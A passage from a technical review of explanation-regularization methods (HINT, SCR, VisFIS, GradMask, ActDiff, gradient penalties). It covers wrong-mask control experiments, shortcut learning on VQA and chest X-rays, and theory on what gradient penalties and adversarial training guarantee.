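| GradMask | 37.5 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random masks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

HINT, SCR and GradMask (the gradient penalty for medical scans) did not significantly outperform the better of the two methods without masks on any of the three datasets. VisFIS did on all three, but when it was trained with random masks, it did worse than ordinary training.

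A drop below ordinary training also shows that random masks can do harm, which makes the correct masks look better by comparison. With a fixed random mask, the sufficiency loss trains the network to answer from objects that may be irrelevant to the question, which encourages guessing from the wording. Hiding a new random selection each time is a fairer control. Used alone on CLEVR-XAI, the sufficiency loss reached 40.9% with human masks and 39.1% with new random selections, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training. The random selections therefore produced more than half of the gain seen with human masks.

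An appendix reports an experiment that used random masks in one of the four losses at a time and kept the human masks in the others. With human masks in all four, accuracy on CLEVR-XAI was 43.8%. It fell to 36.7% with random masks in the sufficiency loss, 39.6% in the alignment loss and 41.9% in the uncertainty loss. It did not fall with random masks in the invariance loss (44.2%).

The invariance loss is the closest of the four to the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. Any benefit it brought in this experiment did not depend on which objects it penalized. The alignment loss also acts on the attribution map, but it needed the right mask, or at least a wrong one made results worse. The control therefore doesn't show that all losses on attribution maps ignore the information in a mask.

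Ying and colleagues also ran saliency guided training, which randomizes low-gradient pixels and penalizes any change in the output. It reached 37.7% on CLEVR-XAI, slightly less than the 39.1% from hiding random objects. This result is relevant to SGQN, which also uses the network's own map to decide what to remove. The comparison is imperfect because the random version trains the network toward the right answer, while saliency guided training only penalizes changes in the output, but it gives no sign that selecting by saliency is better than selecting at random.

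### Were the masks and the tests good enough?

One defence of HINT and SCR is that their masks often marked objects missing from the network's input. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that the object detector had supplied all the relevant information for only 30% of their GQA training questions. Masks usually select objects by location, so if a question is about a cow that the detector has labelled as something else, the loss trains the network to rely on the wrong label. Matching by location marked, on average, 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 of them also matched in content.

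The researchers corrected the training inputs by adding missing objects and fixing wrong labels. They then tested on questions with shifted answer frequencies, using only those for which the detector had found everything relevant. Without any mask-based loss, the correction raised UpDn's accuracy from 55.9% to 62.5%. Adding a mask-based loss to the corrected inputs raised it further, to 68.8% for VisFIS with accurate masks, 66.2% for a simpler loss on attention weights, 64.3% for SCR and 64.2% for HINT.

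Better masks also helped when the inputs stayed the same. Replacing location-based masks with ones that also matched in content raised VisFIS's accuracy from 66.4% to 68.8% but improved HINT and SCR by less than a point. VisFIS therefore seems to use the information in its masks, but the evidence for HINT and SCR remains weak. In a second network, LXMERT, SCR added only 0.1 points and HINT lowered accuracy. On VQA-HAT, whose questions refer less explicitly to particular objects, Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit from corrected inputs and masks.

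Another reply is that equal scores with right and wrong masks don't prove that the networks rely on the same things if a network can pass the test without using the relevant objects. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, measured how often networks answer correctly without properly relying on those objects. On a GQA test with shifted answer frequencies, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly. Its answer was correct and depended properly on the relevant objects for only 14.9% of all questions, and was correct without that dependence for 29.7%. On VQA-CPv2, the dataset used in the study of HINT and SCR, the corresponding figures were 14.2% and 36.2%.

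They therefore built a test that is hard to pass without using the right object. They keep the question but edit the object in the network's input, for example by turning a cat into a dog, so that the right answer changes. UpDn scored 16.3% after ordinary training and 64.4% after training on corrected inputs. Only 3% to 4% of the questions were answered correctly without proper use of the object. The test measures reliance on the object almost directly, and it would be a good setting for repeating the wrong-mask experiment. Their comparison included no networks trained with HINT, SCR or VisFIS, so it doesn't show how those methods would do.

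Given the reply, the 2020 experiment can't rule out that human scores made HINT rely somewhat more on the right regions in a way the test results could not show. But the original argument for HINT and SCR, which took the higher test scores as evidence of better use of the image, still fails.

### Comparing accuracy with the map on chest X-rays

Another check is to measure accuracy and attribution maps in the same networks. If a regularizer works by moving the network's attention to the marked region, the networks whose maps shift most toward that region should gain the most accuracy. Viviano and colleagues tested this on an artificial task and on chest X-rays with planted correlations.

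Besides GradMask and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, they tried a method of their own called ActDiff. For each image $x$ the program makes a copy, $x_{\text{masked}}$, in which it shuffles all the pixels outside the relevance mask. It then penalizes the difference between the network's internal features for the two versions:

$$L = L_c + \lambda\,\big\|o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\big\|_2 .$$

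$L_c$ is the classification loss and $o$ is the activations of a late layer. This is a consistency loss on features instead of answers. If the difference reaches zero, rearranging the background no longer changes the features or anything the network computes from them. But shuffling keeps the background's overall brightness, so the loss would not remove a shortcut based on brightness alone.

The comparison also includes an adversarial method and a network trained only on masked images. In the adversarial method, a second network is trained to predict from the classifier's features whether an image was masked, and the classifier learns to make that prediction fail.

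In the artificial task, the network must distinguish images with one cross from images with two. The position of a box in a lower corner indicates the correct class in training and the wrong one in the test. Ordinary training gave an AUC near 0, so the network ranked almost every pair of test images in the wrong order. ActDiff, the adversarial method and training on masked images all solved the task. The two gradient penalties kept the network from depending entirely on the box, but training with them was unstable and never reached the best scores. Across the training runs, networks whose maps highlighted the crosses also generalized better.

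The network trained on masked images was already an exception. The box never appeared in its training images and the network did well in the test, but its map still highlighted the box. Evidently, a network can be sensitive to something in the background without this reducing its accuracy.

The X-ray tasks are closer to real use. In one, the network had to detect enlarged hearts in scans from two medical centres. 90% of the sick patients came from one centre in training, and 90% came from the other in the test. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier work had found that networks identified the medical centre from the patient's shoulders. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the patient, either front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes that experts had drawn around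 the signs of disease.

The table gives the AUC (guessing scores 0.5) and the overlap between map and mask. To compute the overlap, the researchers selected the map's highest-scoring pixels, matching the number of pixels in the mask. They then divided the area shared by the selection and the mask by the total area the two cover. These maps use integrated gradients, and all figures are averages over ten runs.

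| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In the heart task, ActDiff improved the map most, but training on masked images gave the highest AUC with a map hardly better than the ordinary one. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the map's overlap with the mask fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Overlap also fell, from 0.08 to 0.04, on occlusion maps, which are closer to a measurement of reliance. GradMask improved the pneumonia map but did no better than guessing. Across all the runs, better maps went with higher accuracy for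 the crosses but not for the X-rays.

The pneumonia overlaps are so low that small differences between them mean little. If the boxes covered a tenth of the image, randomly chosen pixels would have an overlap of about 0.05. The table still shows that AUC can rise a lot without the map moving into the boxes.

Without a planted correlation, the mask-based methods brought no real benefit. GradMask changed the AUC by 0.01 on each task. ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63 on the heart task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the pneumonia task.

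Viviano and colleagues caution that a shortcut may lie inside the mask as well as outside it, and that the direction of the beam probably affects the appearance of the whole chest. A network may also learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere. They add that their datasets were small, with about 2,700 training images for pneumonia and 5,500 for hearts, and that the shifts between training and test were large. They say their results do not rule out a link between good maps and good generalization in other settings.

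### How much of the X-ray gain came from the penalty?

The settings in the paper's appendix are another reason for caution, especially about the pneumonia result. When the researchers repeated the search for ActDiff's settings with a wider range of penalty weights, the selected weight was about $10^{-12}$, more than a trillion times smaller than the original 1.6, and the AUC was 0.71, no worse than before.

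They suggest that ActDiff is a strong regularizer even at very small weights, because the pneumonia masks are small. But at a weight of $10^{-12}$, the penalty contributes almost nothing to the training signal, so another difference from ordinary training probably produced most of the gain. One candidate is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and was almost 600 times lower than in the ordinary run. However, the search for the ordinary network's settings could also have chosen a low rate, and didn't. Another possibility is that merely passing the masked copies through the network changed its running averages of activations, which networks of this type use at test time. The paper tests neither explanation.

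The X-ray tasks were hardly a fair test of the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. With the planted correlations, the search chose a penalty weight of $10^{-4}$, the lowest value allowed, so the method was close to ordinary training. Its AUC in the heart task was still 0.13 lower than that of ordinary training, which again suggests that other settings had large effects.

The search also picked the settings that worked best on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, and such images are often unavailable in practice. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same correlation as the training images, and set all penalty weights to 1. In the pneumonia task, ActDiff's AUC was then 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. In the heart task, GradMask still outperformed ordinary training, with 0.74 against 0.64, and training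 on masked images reached 0.78. The heart result is better evidence for mask-based training than the pneumonia result, although neither task included a run with wrong masks.

### When maps do go with accuracy

On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS raised accuracy by seven points, while the rank correlation between its maps and the human masks fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Across all the networks trained on that dataset, average agreement with the human masks was only weakly related to accuracy (correlation 0.14, margin of error 0.19).

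Ying and colleagues found a stronger relationship when they looked at individual questions and separated faithful maps from unfaithful ones. They called a map faithful if, for example, the network stayed just as confident when it received only the objects the map ranked highest. Among questions with highly faithful maps, the network was right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human mask and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. When the map was unfaithful, agreement with the mask did almost nothing to predict whether the network was right.

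This fits the idea that relying on the right objects leads to right answers. But it doesn't show that training on maps produces that reliance. Easy questions could produce both good maps and right answers. An attribution penalty may also make the map less faithful, in which case the map is no longer useful for checking whether the penalty worked.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a network to judge whether short film reviews were positive, using a penalty that pushed the attention weights in its top layer toward words that people had marked as important. On longer reviews from other sources, the penalty improved classification by between 0.2 and 2.1 points. The attention map's agreement with the human markings rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose only from 57.5 to 57.8 when measured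 with DecompX, an attribution method that follows information through all the layers and was not used in training. The penalty changed the top layer's attention map, but the network apparently used much the same words as before.

The researchers forced a deeper change by setting a strict limit on the explanation loss and computing the map from the attention weights of all layers. The DecompX score then rose to 81.3, so the network probably did rely more on the marked words. But its classification scores got worse, by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the reviews from other sources. The small gain from the ordinary penalty therefore did not come from greater reliance on the marked words, and increasing that reliance did not help. This may be partly because words outside the human markings also carry useful information.

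### A newer test with known shortcuts

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four VisFIS losses separately on images in which they controlled the shortcut. Each image shows an item of clothing in front of a photograph. In training, one of three shortcuts (a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole image) matched the clothing class in 50%, 80% or 95% of cases. In the test, the shortcuts were random.

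The sufficiency loss, which here trains the model on the clothing with the background removed, raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The invariance and alignment losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, but increased the share of the map that lay on the clothing by up to 14 points. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the weight of each loss by accuracy on the test with random shortcuts.

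They also tested the trained networks on images containing only the clothing or only the shortcut. Networks trained with the sufficiency loss did better on the clothing alone and depended less on the square or the background. With the two losses applied to the map, these changes were smaller and less consistent. The tint was hard to remove with any method because it also covers the clothing. Training on maps also improved gradient-based maps much more than maps from occlusion and other methods that alter the input, so part of the improvement was only a change in how the maps looked.

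In one case with the corner square, using all four losses together raised accuracy, reduced reliance on the square and moved the maps toward the clothing. But a faithfulness test showed that the maps had become less accurate descriptions of the network. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the training changed the explanation more than the behaviour. This suggests that training can change a network's behaviour as intended while also changing its maps in ways that don't reflect its behaviour, so a better-looking map may exaggerate a real improvement.

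The study compares different losses but always uses correct masks, so its results separate changes in behaviour from changes in the map but cannot show how much of the accuracy gain depends on the mask. The researchers propose training on deliberately uninformative masks as future work.

### Wrong masks for agents

The papers on SGQN, SCPL and GABRIL report no runs with wrong masks. The closest test is the GazeAct robot experiment, in which arbitrary attention targets lowered success. But as with VisFIS, wrong targets may themselves hurt performance, which would make human gaze look better by comparison.

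A simple control for SGQN would be to give one agent the mask from a different, randomly chosen frame, which would have a realistic shape but usually keep the wrong pixels. Another agent could keep a new random 5% of the pixels each time. If these agents scored as well as the original against moving backgrounds, the benefit would come from masking in general. The VQA results are a reason to use more than one kind of wrong mask, because a fixed wrong mask can teach the agent something harmful, while one that keeps changing mostly acts as noise.

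## What the mathematics says a gradient penalty guarantees

A gradient penalty trains a network to have small input gradients, which protects it against small changes to its input. It doesn't guarantee that the network's decision will stay the same after a large change, such as a lamp switching on.

### Protection against small changes

Suppose someone changes an image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, relate the largest possible effect on the loss $\mathcal L$ to the input gradient:

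$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\big|\mathcal L(x+\delta)-\mathcal L(x)\big|\;\approx\;\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

With $p=\infty$, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, and the right side is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. With $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed $\epsilon$, and the right side is $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

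If every pixel in an 84 by 84 game frame has a gradient of 0.001 or −0.001, an attacker who moves each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction raises the loss by about 0.07. Moving the pixels by 0.01 in random directions would typically change the loss by less than 0.001, because most of the effects cancel. The gradient norm therefore measures the worst-case change in loss, which can be much larger than the change caused by ordinary camera noise.

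The same paper shows that, for small $\epsilon$, training on equal parts original and adversarially altered images amounts to adding $\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|_q$ to the loss, so adversarial training with small alterations is nearly the same method as a gradient penalty.

A masked penalty gives a narrower guarantee. If only the marked pixels may change, only their gradients enter the bound. If those gradients are zero at a training image, slight changes to its marked region do almost no harm. For the driving agent, a slightly brighter or dimmer dashboard light would have little effect.

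Even this protection may not carry over to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, and suggest that on new images networks may return to the gradient behaviour they had before training. They prove that in common networks at the start of training, the sum of absolute gradients grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so a network whose frames have four times as many pixels starts out twice as vulnerable. Strong regularization weakened this dependence in their experiments.

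### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse networks with one layer, which score an input by a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never decreases. The worst change of at most $\epsilon$ per feature turns this into

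$$g\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

They define the strength of feature $i$ as $a_i=\mathbb E[y\,x_i]$, after centring the features. If the feature is independent of the others once the label is known, the average change $\Delta_i$ that one training step makes to its weight satisfies

$$\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,\Delta_i \;\le\; \bar g'\,\big(\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)\,a_i-\epsilon\big),$$

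where $\bar g'$, the average slope of the loss, is at least zero. If the feature's strength is below $\epsilon$, the right side is negative and the weight shrinks toward zero. The theorem describes one average step and not the network at the end of training.

In one-layer networks, sparse weights produce sparse attribution maps. Chalasani and colleagues show that integrated gradients between a baseline $u$ and an input $x$ divide the change in output among features in proportion to $w_i(x_i-u_i)$, so a feature with zero weight receives zero attribution. They also prove that, for these networks, adding a penalty on the largest total attribution of the loss between an input and any nearby altered input is exactly equivalent to adversarial training.

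The effect also appeared in their experiments on deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient of the maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. Penalizing large weights raised the coefficient by 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On two tabular datasets, where the networks had one layer, the two methods produced similar sparsity. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) also found sparser maps with little or no loss of accuracy, using larger convolutional networks on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

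None of this favours relevant features over shortcuts. Suppose all features are 1 or −1, the dashboard light agrees with the correct action 95% of the time, and each of many patches of the street agrees 60% of the time. The light's strength is 0.9 and each patch's is 0.2. With $\epsilon=0.3$, adversarial training shrinks the weights on the street patches, while a small weight on the light grows. The map becomes sparser because the network stops using the street patches, which are the evidence it should use.

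Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer. They let the dataset and the network grow while $\epsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. The best networks for a close variant of adversarial training then approach a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimizes

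$$\mathbb E\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to $\epsilon$. The first term is a sum of absolute values, a standard way of encouraging sparsity.

The theorem assumes that the training distribution has positive density everywhere in the input region, which excludes the case where the dashboard light and the street always agree. Under this assumption, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has at most one minimizer because it is strictly convex, so the sparsity term cannot affect which minimizer is selected. Sparse maps in networks trained with this loss must therefore come from something the limit leaves out, such as attacks of a fixed size or limited data.

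In experiments by Lunk and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training against attacks that could change each pixel only slightly made gradients sparser at about the same accuracy. Weight penalties and training against attacks limited by Euclidean size did not increase sparsity, which supports the idea that the per-pixel limit matters.

### When explanations reduce the need for labels

An explanation can also help by ruling out some of the functions a network might learn. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, study a learner with $n$ labelled examples and $k$ examples with explanations. A function $\phi(h,x)$ measures how far model $h$ violates the explanation at $x$, and $\mathcal H_\tau$ contains the models whose average violation is at most $\tau$. If $h$ has the fewest training errors among models that satisfy the constraint on the $k$ examples,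 then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\operatorname{err}(h)\le \operatorname{err}(h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k})+2R_n(\mathcal H_{\tau+\varepsilon_k})+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Here $h^*_{\tau-\varepsilon_k}$ is the most accurate model that satisfies a constraint stricter by $\varepsilon_k$, a small margin that accounts for having only $k$ explanations. $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A constraint lowers this term by shrinking the set, but it raises the first term if it excludes good models.

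For linear models with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much the bound on $R_n$ shrinks when the learner knows the direction of a reference model's gradient to within an angle $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$ radians, about six degrees, their bound is 23% of the standard bound for 100 input features and 10% for 10,000. The last term of the inequality does not shrink, so the total error bound improves proportionally less.

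For a network with $m$ hidden units and total output weight at most $B$, their bound beats the standard one when $\tau$, the allowed distance from the reference gradient, is less than $2B/(3m)$. With 100 units and $B=10$, the network's gradient must be within 0.067 of the reference gradient almost everywhere, not just at the training points. A relevance mask gives much less information, since it only marks some gradients that should be near zero. The general inequality also covers masks, but it doesn't determine how much they help.

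In these theorems, error means error on the training distribution. If the dashboard light always agrees with the correct action there, a network that uses only the light has no error. The theorems show how explanations can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't show that explanations make a policy robust to new conditions.

The theory also requires the constraints to hold on new data. In a test with two-layer networks and 20 explained examples, Pukdee and colleagues found that a simple penalty matched the reference gradients on new inputs less closely than their own method did. Their method alternates between fitting a teacher that satisfies the constraint and training a student on the teacher's outputs.

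### A flat gradient can hide a large change

Consider a network whose output depends only on the shortcut $x_2$, which is always 1 or −1:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\tanh(10x_2).$$

The output is almost exactly 1 when $x_2=1$ and −1 when $x_2=-1$. If the car brakes whenever $f$ is positive, the lamp has complete control of the brake. But the gradient at either value is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=\frac{10}{\cosh^2(10)}\approx 0.00000008 .$$

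The squared gradient is about $7\times10^{-15}$, so the penalty is negligible even with a weight of 1,000. Multiplying the gradient by the distance between the two values predicts an output change of 0.00000016, about twelve million times smaller than the actual change.

Networks built from rectified linear units, which output $\max(0,z)$, can make the gradient exactly zero. For example,

$$f(x_2)=2\max(0,x_2+0.5)-2\max(0,x_2-0.5)-1$$

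equals −1 at $x_2=-1$ and 1 at $x_2=1$, and is flat at both. No penalty weight, however large, can make a penalty on these gradients detect the shortcut.

Integrated gradients catch the shortcut. In the $\tanh$ example, with $x_2=-1$ as the baseline and $x_2=1$ as the input, the attribution to $x_2$ is

$$2\int_0^1 \frac{10}{\cosh^2\!\big(10(2t-1)\big)}\,dt=\tanh(10)-\tanh(-10)\approx 2 .$$

The choice of baseline matters because a baseline that also had $x_2=1$ would give $x_2$ an attribution of zero. The gradient exceeds 0.1 at only about 30% of the points between the two values, so a single random sample, as used for expected gradients, often misses the lamp's effect, but sampling over repeated training steps detects it.

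A consistency loss detects the shortcut more directly. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to −1 shifts the output by 2, so the squared difference is 4. But the change must be large enough. Changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0.9 shifts the output by less than 0.00000003, so the loss misses the shortcut, just as the gradient penalty does.

There is also evidence of this problem in large image networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) uses 1,000 ImageNet validation images to compare a network trained with a gradient-norm penalty to an adversarially trained one. The two networks had similar gradients at the images. But a short distance away, in the direction of an attack, the gradient-penalized network had much higher curvature, and its loss and gradients rose more than the other network's.

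### Smoothing and larger perturbations

A penalty at the training points can control behaviour elsewhere if the function cannot bend sharply between them. For example, if the slope is at most 0.1 everywhere, moving $x_2$ from −1 to 1 changes the output by at most 0.2. But the same limit applies to the relevant input $x_1$, so the network may also respond too weakly to the street.

Heo and colleagues try to formalize this trade-off. They model the learned function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions whose length scales determine how quickly the functions can vary. The average inverse squared length scale is $\alpha/\beta$, so a small value means smooth functions. With the gradient in $x_2$ fixed at zero at every training point, their first theorem states that

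$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ gives the order of growth and leaves out constant factors. They conclude that a gradient penalty works across the whole input space only if $\alpha/\beta$ is small, which makes the function smooth in the relevant direction as well.

Their second theorem concerns training on changed values of $x_2$:

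$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

$C$ is the greatest distance along $x_2$ from any possible input to one on which the trained function has a low loss. $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in $x_2$, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. If training covers the possible values of $x_2$ well, $C$ is small and the function needn't be smooth everywhere.

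These results are better read as arguments about smoothness than as strict guarantees. The first fails when all the training labels are zero, because the fitted function is then constant at zero. Its proof also assumes that $\delta$ is much smaller than the distance to every training point. The proof of the second treats a sum as if all its terms had the same sign, which need not be true.

The general point still holds, since the two worked examples demonstrate it exactly. Heo and colleagues also show it with a three-layer network on two-dimensional data. With the gradient penalty alone, the decision boundary ran parallel to the $x_2$ axis near every training point but curved in between. A strong penalty on the weights straightened it, and so did training on guaranteed output bounds for a whole range of $x_2$ values, without any weight penalty.

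### Many irrelevant features

Perturbation has a weakness of its own when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues demonstrate it with a linear model that predicts a number $y$. Each of $D$ irrelevant inputs equals $y$ in training, while the relevant input equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Training adds independent random noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant inputs. The fitted weights are

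$$w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each},\qquad w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With $K=10$ and one irrelevant input, the relevant weight is 0.91. With 1,000 irrelevant inputs, it is 0.01, and the irrelevant inputs have a combined weight of 0.99. Each irrelevant input is unreliable, but their noise averages out, so the network can still recover $y$ from them. The same can happen with an irrelevant region of an image if it has thousands of pixels that all reveal the answer.

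This proof applies to added random noise, but not to every other perturbation method. An adversary could shift all the irrelevant inputs in the same direction, and the shifts would add up instead of cancelling. That worst case is easy to find in a linear model, but the search may miss it in a deep network, which is why Heo and colleagues expect their worst-case method to struggle with many irrelevant pixels too. Replacing the irrelevant values with unrelated ones would also avoid the averaging problem, because it removes the originals from the input.

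### How the experiments compare

The digit test described earlier, in which a decoy fills half the image, fits this account. With random noise on the decoy, accuracy on the worst-classified digit was only 19.5%, far below the result for worst-case changes. Accuracy also depended on the size of the worst-case changes. It was 13.6% when Heo and colleagues limited them to 0.1 per pixel, 40.1% at a limit of 1, and 52.8% at a limit of 2.

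The leaf photographs give a clearer test of locality. The researchers added increasingly strong noise to the background and measured each method's percentage accuracy on the class it handled worse.

| Training method | Weak noise | Medium noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5 | 38.1 | 22.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1 | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| Worst-case changes plus gradient penalty | 67.2 | 60.6 | 50.8 |

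The gradient penalty did about as well as the combination with weak noise but was 16 points behind with strong noise, as expected if its protection is mainly local.

Penalizing other attributions did not solve the problem in practice. In the digit test, penalizing integrated gradients gave a worst-digit accuracy of 17.6%, less than half that of the plain gradient penalty. Adding worst-case changes raised it to 62.1%, still far below the accuracy from combining worst-case changes with the plain penalty. Heo and colleagues don't explain the poor result for integrated gradients, but it shows that penalizing an attribution that detects a shortcut in a worked example does not necessarily improve training. In a small vision transformer, penalizing attention maps left worst-digit accuracy at 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while worst-case changes raised it to 37.4%.

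To test directly whether networks relied on the coloured patches in benign skin-lesion images, the researchers painted over each patch with its average colour. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for networks trained on worst-case changes, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for those trained on guaranteed bounds. Both still seemed to depend on the patch, although results varied by about 17 points between runs. The paper does not report this test for the gradient penalty alone.

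On these images, training took 2.3 times as long with the gradient penalty as ordinary training did, 4.9 times as long with worst-case changes, and 7.0 times as long with the combination. Guaranteed bounds took 2.2 times as long, but they work poorly in large networks.

### One score can hide what decides the action

A network with several possible answers usually computes a raw score $z_a$ for each and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

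$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} .$$

Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the network's output probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can be any function $g(x)$ of the image. The gradient of every raw score then changes by $\nabla g(x)$, while the network's decisions stay the same.

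For example, a driving agent might see a street feature $u$ and a background feature $v$ and choose between braking and driving on. The table shows two versions of its policy. The second version adds $-3v$ to the scores of both actions in the first.

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Score for braking | $u+3v$ | $u$ |
| Score for driving on | $0$ | $-3v$ |
| Gradient of braking score in $u$ | 1 | 1 |
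| Gradient of braking score in $v$ | 3 | 0 |
| Probability of braking at $u=1,\ v=1$ | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Probability of braking at $u=1,\ v=-1$ | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The background no longer appears in the map for braking, but it affects braking exactly as much as before, so only the display has changed. Integrated gradients and occlusion don't reveal this influence when applied to the braking score alone, because the altered score doesn't depend on $v$.

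Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the upper-left cell of a late layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every class score. The highlighted region in Grad-CAM maps of the raw scores moved to the upper-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze. The probabilities didn't change, and neither did maps computed from them.

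Lerma and Lucas altered the network by hand, and others have trained networks to mislead attribution tools. An ordinary explanation regularizer could have the same effect unintentionally. Adding a shared function $g$ to every raw score doesn't change the classification loss, so training with a penalty on one raw score can freely change $g$ to improve the map. The last layer of most networks can represent many such functions by adding the same weights to every answer. A penalty on large weights would limit this somewhat, but both versions in the table have the same total squared weight, 10.

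Several methods avoid this problem because a shared function cancels out of what they penalize:

- Ross and colleagues penalize the gradient of log-probabilities.
- GradMask uses the difference between two class scores.
- Saliency guided training compares class probabilities, although it may still rank pixels by a raw score.
- SCPL's third loss compares the agent's action probabilities on clean and altered frames.

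Penalizing the squared gradient of each raw score separately also prevents complete hiding. In the example, the two scores' gradients in $v$ must differ by 3, so their squares must add up to at least 4.5. Penalizing the gradient of the scores' sum would not work, because shifting both scores by $-1.5v$ removes the background from the sum.

Log-probabilities and losses still have the locality problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the gradient with respect to a single pixel can change by as much as 10.

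Raw-score gradients often look sensible even though they needn't reflect the decision. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because they partly reflect how typical an image is of its class. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked lowest. Maps from a network trained with a gradient penalty identified the pixels unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own maps did. A penalty can therefore produce maps that match the important parts of images well but don't describe one particular network's decisions.

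### What this means for Q-values

For agents that learn Q-values, a similar result follows by derivation. Let $g(s)$ depend on the state but not on the action, and define

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)+g(s).$$

Adding $g(s)$ changes every action's Q-value by the same amount, so the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value, stays the same. But the gradient with respect to the image changes by $\nabla_s g(s)$. The same is true in soft actor-critic, where the policy learns to favour actions with higher Q-values than the alternatives.

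Unlike the softmax case, training does restrict $g$. An exact Q-function for the best policy satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. For $\tilde Q$ to satisfy the same equation, $g(s)$ must equal $\gamma\,\mathbb E[g(s')]$ for every state and action. The largest absolute value of a bounded $g$ would then be at most $\gamma$ times itself, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $g$ must be zero. Fitting returns therefore removes this freedom if the fit is exact everywhere. In practice the fit is approximate, and nothing checks it in states that never occur in training, such as an empty road with the brake light on.

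Even a perfectly accurate Q-value map may not show what decides the action. Suppose a game gives more reward when more time $t$ is left, and a ball's position $u$ determines the better move:

$$Q(s,\text{left})=10t+u,\qquad Q(s,\text{right})=10t-u .$$

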